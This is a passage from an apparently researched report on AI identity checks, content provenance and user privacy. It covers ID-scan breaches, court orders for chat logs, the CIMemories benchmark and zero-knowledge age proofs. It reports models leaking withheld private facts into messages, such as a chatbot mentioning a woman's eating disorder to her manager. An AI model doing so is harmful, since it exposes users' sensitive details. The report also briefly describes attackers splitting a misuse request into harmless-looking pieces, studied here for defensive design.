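| Refuses everyone | 930 | 0 | 930 |
| Helps holders after checking the target | 190 | 2 | 390 |
| Checks the target, but helps only half of the other holders | 560 | 1 | 660 |
| Helps every holder whatever the target | 190 | 22 | 2,390 |

The overtrusting model does more than twice as much harm as one that refuses everyone, even though the credentials and the information about the targets are accurate. Six such requests, instead of 20, would be enough to make it the more harmful of the two.

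Trusting the credential too little does much less harm than trusting it too much. The model in the third row loses about half of the benefit but still does better than one without credentials. This asymmetry comes from the assumption that wrongly helping does 100 times as much harm as wrongly refusing. If wrongly refusing did more harm, as it might when a verified paramedic asks for emergency medical advice, trusting the credential too little would be the worse mistake.

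### How models weigh sources

It is hard to find a published experiment that tests whether a model judges a picture better when given a validated Content Credential. The closest research is on text from sources that disagree.

*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gives models conflicting but equally plausible facts, so that only their sources, such as newspapers, governments or social media, can influence which one a model chooses. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) puts a model in a group conversation where one source's estimate differs from the others', and varies whether that source has authority or a declared conflict of interest. It measures the model's reliance on that source as (*ŷ* − *c*)/(*a* − *c*), where *a* is the source's estimate, *c* is the average of the others and *ŷ* is the model's answer. If the others average 100, the source estimates 140 and the model answers 130, the result is 0.75.

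Whether 0.75 is too high depends on how reliable the source is, which the formula leaves out. *What Counts as Evidence?*, published in October 2026, similarly cautions about its own results that a model that responds to signs of credibility isn't necessarily judging correctly. It adds that people could exploit such responses by attaching misleading descriptions to their sources.

Asking a model to assess credibility for itself may not help much. In a small trial reported in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model first rated how trustworthy each retrieved document was. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, barely changed, going from 85.03 to 85.19. The trial doesn't show that signed credentials would make as little difference, because a credential would give a model firmer information than its own impression of a document.

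A proper test of credentials would have to include inaccurate captions, because greater confidence in a model's answers doesn't show that its judgement has improved. A model that accepted the caption about the fire service because the roof picture had a valid manifest would be relying too much on the manifest, but a test with only accurate captions would count that as a success.

### How people read labels and their absence

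Jia and colleagues warn that a provenance label may lead people, too, to take a credible record as proof that the content is true. The label's wording and placement affect this, as does how a platform treats pictures without a label. Young and colleagues expect confusion if each platform decides for itself how to show, or whether to hide, credentials that come from less secure devices.

Labels also change how people see the items that don't have them. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which only some items carried a credibility warning. The unlabelled items gained credibility, which researchers call the implied truth effect, even after participants had been told how the labelling worked. The paper also describes an experiment in which people read human-written Airbnb profiles. Attributing a profile to AI lowered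 trust in it only when readers believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles.

The implied truth effect is partly rational. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pictures are AI-generated and a platform labels 40 of them. About 6% of the 960 unlabelled pictures are then AI-generated, down from 10% of the full set, so they deserve slightly more trust than before. But it would be wrong to conclude that an unlabelled picture must be real, because 60 of them are AI-generated.

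*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a C2PA manifest as evidence when present and "silent when absent". Viewers may still draw conclusions from its absence, and those conclusions probably depend on which labels they are used to seeing. An unmarked photograph of a flood gains credibility on a platform that marks AI-generated pictures, but may lose it on one that marks pictures from secure cameras. Many platforms will soon show both kinds of label, and we can't predict from experiments with warnings alone whether an unmarked photograph will then gain or lose credibility.

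## What the records cost in privacy, and what better design can save

Thieves can steal the records a company keeps about people, and courts can order the company to hand them over. Both had happened by late 2026, although the large thefts were from companies other than AI providers.

### Stolen identity documents

The chat platform Discord used an outside company to review users' appeals against decisions about their age. In 2025, hackers broke into that company's systems. Discord told The Record that the breach may have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents, and that the hackers were claiming higher numbers to extort money. An appeal process makes an automated age check fairer, but this one also created the collection of documents that the breach may have exposed.

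A far larger theft came to light in September 2026. Help Net Security's *IDScan confirms breach after 153 million driver’s licenses leak on dark web* (2026) reports that a criminal marketplace was selling access to scans of 153 million driving licences, as well as 10 million identity cards and 579,000 medical cards. The journalist Brian Krebs checked that the data were real and traced them to IDScan, which verifies customers for car rental firms, shops and cannabis dispensaries. IDScan confirmed that someone may have copied customer information but didn't say how many people this affected. Smalley's *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans* (2026) adds that IDScan's notice included an instruction to search engines not to list the page.

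The nearest case in AI involves Persona, which checks identities for OpenAI and Anthropic. In February 2026, researchers found nearly 2,500 of its files open on the internet. The files held code for Persona's interface, not users' documents. Persona's chief executive said the same code already runs on every user's device (Gioino, 2026, *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*). But the code showed that Persona can run 269 checks, including comparing faces with watchlists. Clients choose which checks to run, so someone who submits a passport to prove their age may not know what else it will be used for.

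Anthropic began asking some users for a photo ID, and sometimes a selfie, in April 2026. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that a policy taking effect in July covered appeals by a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned. A contractor, Persona, holds the documents, and Anthropic doesn't store the images itself. Documents can still leak through a contractor, as Discord users' documents did.

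Deleting documents quickly limits how many a thief can steal at once. If a company checks 1,000 people a day and keeps each document for a week, a thief who breaks in once can copy about 7,000 documents. If it keeps them for a year, the thief can copy about 365,000. Quick deletion helps much less if the thief stays in the system all year, copying each document as it arrives.

### Private chats in a copyright case

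The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* gives the company's side of the dispute. In May 2025, the newspaper demanded 1.4 billion user conversations as evidence. It also asked the court to make OpenAI keep every chat, including those that users chose to delete. A preservation order kept OpenAI from honouring users' deletions for several months.

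The court eventually ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes them as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that left out business, education and API customers. OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only part of it. A magistrate judge rejected that plan, and a district judge upheld her decision in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). In March, Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported an order for another 88 million output logs. OpenAI says Anthropic was willing to produce five million of its users' conversations in another case.

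OpenAI masked personal details in the 20 million chats and restricted what the newspaper's side could copy. These measures lower the risk, but a conversation can identify someone without naming her. The bookkeeper's account of resigning from Harlow's because the director wanted backdated invoices would identify her to anyone who worked there.

This is another case of function creep. The newspaper had a legitimate reason to want evidence, but the users had nothing to do with the dispute. Deleting logs protects users, but it can also look like destroying evidence. In the summer of 2026, the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting chat logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied breaking the preservation order.

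A criminal investigation would put a user at greater risk than this sample did. Police with a warrant usually want one particular person's account, so masking the name would defeat their purpose. The longer a chatbot has been storing memories about that person, the more police can obtain with a single warrant.

Outsiders may also read chats without a court order. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users allege, in a proposed class action, that OpenAI lets staff at other companies review conversations without users' consent.

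### Facts that models reveal to the wrong person

Memory can also expose people without theft or legal action, as when a chatbot mentioned a woman's eating disorder in an email to her manager. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested how often models make this kind of mistake.

The researchers generated ten fictional people with an average of 147 facts each. They paired each person with about 46 writing tasks, such as applying for a loan or describing symptoms to an emergency room. GPT-5 labelled which facts each task required and which the message should leave out. It did this three times, in the role of someone very concerned about privacy, then fairly concerned, then unconcerned. The researchers scored only the facts that got the same label all three times. On average, a task had about 7 facts to share and 84 to withhold.

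Each model received all of a person's facts and wrote every message five times. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, counted a fact as revealed only if the message stated it in full. In the table, "leaked" is the share of facts that the model revealed at least once in a task where it should have withheld them. "Included" is the average share of the necessary facts that it put in its messages.

| Model | Leaked | Included |
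|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

These leaks add up over many messages. After one task, GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of the facts. After 40 tasks it had leaked 9.6%, or 25.1% if it wrote each message five times. Suppose each sensitive fact has a 0.2% chance of appearing in any one message that should omit it. The chance that it appears at least once in 130 such messages is 1 − 0.998¹³⁰, or about 23%. A model can therefore leak little in a short trial and still reveal a lot about someone who uses it every day.

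Some of the leaks were bizarre, such as a message to an emergency room that mentioned a withheld bonus and one to a landlord that mentioned the user's suspended nursing licence. More often, the model chose the right subject but included too much detail. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 82% of the financial facts the office needed, but also leaked 14% of those it didn't need.

When asked to share only the absolute minimum, GPT-5 leaked less but also left out more of the necessary facts. Letting a model reason before it answered reduced leaks with almost no loss of necessary facts, though the evidence is a comparison of only one pair of Qwen models.

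The test is limited because the people were invented, the models date from 2025, and GPT-5 was tested against labels it had produced itself. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* adds that the published dataset lacks many of its labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

Training can reduce leaks. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small model trained to respect context leaked less than 5% of the facts after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% before training. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that further training for helpfulness can make a model worse at withholding private facts. One of its examples is a visa application that mentions an inheritance dispute. A company would need to repeat the privacy test whenever it retrains a model.

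### Proving "licensed and over 18" without a name

Training a model to be discreet doesn't protect a stored passport scan. Digital credentials could let a user prove the necessary facts without sending one, and *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web in breach* (McConvey, 2026) argues that the IDScan theft strengthens the case for them.

Suppose an AI provider gives detailed advice on restricted pesticides only to licensed users over 18, and people can get the licence at 16. A scan of the licence would prove both facts, but it would also show the user's name and address. With selective disclosure, she can show some fields of a digital licence and hide the rest:

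1. The licensing authority writes the fields, including her name, "licensed: yes" and "over 18: yes", and adds a different random number to each.
2. It hashes each field together with its random number, then signs the list of hashes.
3. Her phone sends the provider the two required fields, their random numbers and the signed list. It also signs a fresh number from the provider, so that nobody else can reuse a copy.
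4. The provider hashes the two fields, finds the results in the list and checks both signatures.

The list contains a hash of her name, but the provider can't find the name by trying likely ones because it doesn't know the random number. However, if her phone sends the same signed list on every visit, the provider can recognise her. Two providers could compare their lists and tell that she is the same person, and the authority could match the lists to her name if it kept a copy.

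A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting the provider check that a statement is true without learning anything else. Her phone proves that it holds a validly signed licence with the right contents, but never shows the signature.

Someone can prove they know a secret without revealing it. Suppose the phone stores a secret number, *x* = 7, and the provider has only *y* = 13, the remainder when 2⁷ is divided by 23.

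1. The phone picks a random number *r* = 4 and sends *t* = 16, the remainder when 2⁴ is divided by 23.
2. The provider sends back a random challenge, *c* = 3.
3. The phone calculates *r* + *cx* = 4 + 21 = 25. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps when divided by 23, so it subtracts 22 and sends *s* = 3.
4. The provider checks that 2ˢ and *t* × *yᶜ* leave the same remainder. Both leave 8, so it accepts the proof.

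The provider can't work out *x* from *s*, because it doesn't know *r*. A phone without *x* could prepare a correct answer to only one of the 11 possible challenges. Real systems use numbers so large that guessing the challenge or calculating *x* from *y* is hopeless.

In the licence proof, the signature and the hidden fields are secrets like *x*, and the phone proves that they satisfy the equation for a valid signature. To prove that she is at least 18, it counts the days from her date of birth to the latest date an 18-year-old could have been born. On 1 December 2026, that date is 1 December 2008. If she was born on 10 May 1990, the number is 6,780. Her phone proves that the number can be written with 16 binary digits, without revealing the digits. A 17-year-old's number would be negative and couldn't be written that way.

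The provider learns that the user is licensed and over 18 without holding a scan of her ID that it could lose. It still can't tell whether she borrowed the phone or what she'll do with the advice. The authority still knows who she is, and her internet address or the wording of her question may identify her.

A personhood credential uses similar methods to show only that its holder is a real person, and each person can usually have only one. It could stop someone from opening a thousand accounts, but it establishes only the first of the five facts a provider would need before helping with a break-in test.

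Providers also have to accept these credentials. Anthropic refused digital and mobile IDs when it introduced its checks, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude* (2026). A user with a private digital licence would have had to show a physical document.

### Privacy and verification in C2PA

Two of the weaknesses that researchers found in C2PA came from attempts to protect privacy. One is that C2PA leaves part of the file unprotected so that a photographer can delete her coordinates later, but this also lets anyone replace them with false ones.

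*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* proposes handling such deletions with additional signatures and protecting the whole file. The method used for the digital licence could also work. The camera would sign a hash of the coordinates and a random number, and store both separately. The photographer could then delete them without breaking the signature, but false coordinates wouldn't match the hash. Without the random number, a computer could quickly find the location by hashing every possibility, since a city 20 kilometres across has only four million ten-metre squares.

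Redacting an assertion, which C2PA already allows, hides a location from later readers but not from anyone who has an earlier copy.

The second weakness is that when people look at a picture, their software may leave a record on an outside server. C2PA warns in its security guidance that an attacker could use this to frame someone by listing a banned image as an ingredient of an innocent one. The viewer would see only the innocent picture, but their software would request data about the banned one.

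Checking whether a certificate has been revoked creates a similar risk. Under the only method C2PA allows, the validator sends the authority a query about a particular certificate, which can reveal whose pictures someone is viewing. C2PA therefore makes the check optional. If the validator could instead download a list of all revoked certificates and search it locally, the authority would learn only that someone requested the list.

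*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* argues that these lists protect privacy better and that checking for revocation should be compulsory. The lists can become long, and a copy downloaded once a day may be up to a day out of date. These are small drawbacks given that two validators failed to report Nikon's revocation more than six months after it happened. C2PA could improve both privacy and security by requiring validators to check such lists.

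### What each remedy gives up

Most of the other remedies involve a real sacrifice, because hiding a fact also prevents anyone from using it as evidence.

| Remedy | What it hides, and from whom | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction in a manifest | A statement, from later readers | That statement as evidence |
| Selective disclosure | Unneeded fields, from the provider | A name to trace if the user lies |
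| Zero-knowledge proof | Unneeded fields and links between visits, from the provider | Any way to recognise the user again |
| Personhood credential | Who the person is, from the provider | Evidence of role, authorisation or intention |
| Storage on the user's device | Memories that a question doesn't need, from the provider | A history the provider can trust |
| Expiry | Old records, from later thieves and courts | Old facts that still matter |
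| Separated memories | Facts about one part of life, from a model working on another | Connections between the two |
| Temporary chat | One conversation, from later ones | Anything in it that later advice needs |

Expiry would protect the bookkeeper if someone stole the chatbot's records. But if the chatbot's memories of her expired after six months, it would no longer have her reason for leaving Harlow's when the firm offered her a new job.

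Keeping health memories apart from work memories would prevent leaks like the email to the manager, but a system can misjudge which part of life a question belongs to. If the woman in recovery from anorexia asked about fasting while planning a cycling race, the system might treat this as a question about sport and not consider her illness. Separating memories can also make them unintelligible. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* gives the example of a profile that names its subject once and then calls him "he". A memory stored apart from that first entry would no longer show who "he" was.

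A temporary chat keeps a conversation out of memory, but the provider still has to process it and may keep a copy for a time.

Storing memories on the user's own phone protects them better against theft from the provider and against orders for the provider to hand over its records. But if the model runs on the provider's computers, the phone still has to send the relevant memories with each question, and a court could order the provider to keep them.

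### Records that have to stay linked

Privacy is easiest to protect when a check needs only one fact at one moment. A provider that wants to know whether someone is over 18 doesn't need a passport scan, and a validator can check a certificate without revealing who is viewing the picture. Memory kept for the user's own benefit can be stored on her device, because nobody else has to trust it. She can delete whatever she likes, though she may get worse advice.

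Account history is different because the provider uses it to decide whether to trust the user. Suppose an attacker divides a break-in into ten requests that each look harmless. If every request comes with a fresh zero-knowledge proof, the provider can't link the requests to one person and recognize the attack. It also can't ban the attacker, who can return looking like a new customer.

A compromise is to give each person a pseudonym that stays the same at one provider but differs at every other. The provider can then notice a pattern of misuse and ban the account, but other companies can't use the pseudonym to link their records to the provider's. However, the provider still has a long history of everything the person asked. A thief could steal that history or a court could demand it, and its contents might reveal who the person is.

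Users could keep the history themselves and show it when they want to be trusted, but a dishonest user would leave out the incriminating parts. To prevent this, the provider could store a hash of the full history and reject any version that didn't match. The provider would then hold much less information between visits, but it would still have to read the history to base a decision on it. It also couldn't use the history to monitor users who never chose to show it.

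Accountability creates a similar problem with names. If the bank's security engineer uses an AI system to attack a supplier, someone has to be able to find out who she is. An independent organisation could hold her name and release it only after serious misuse, so the provider never had it. But a thief could target that organisation, and a court could order it to hand over her name.
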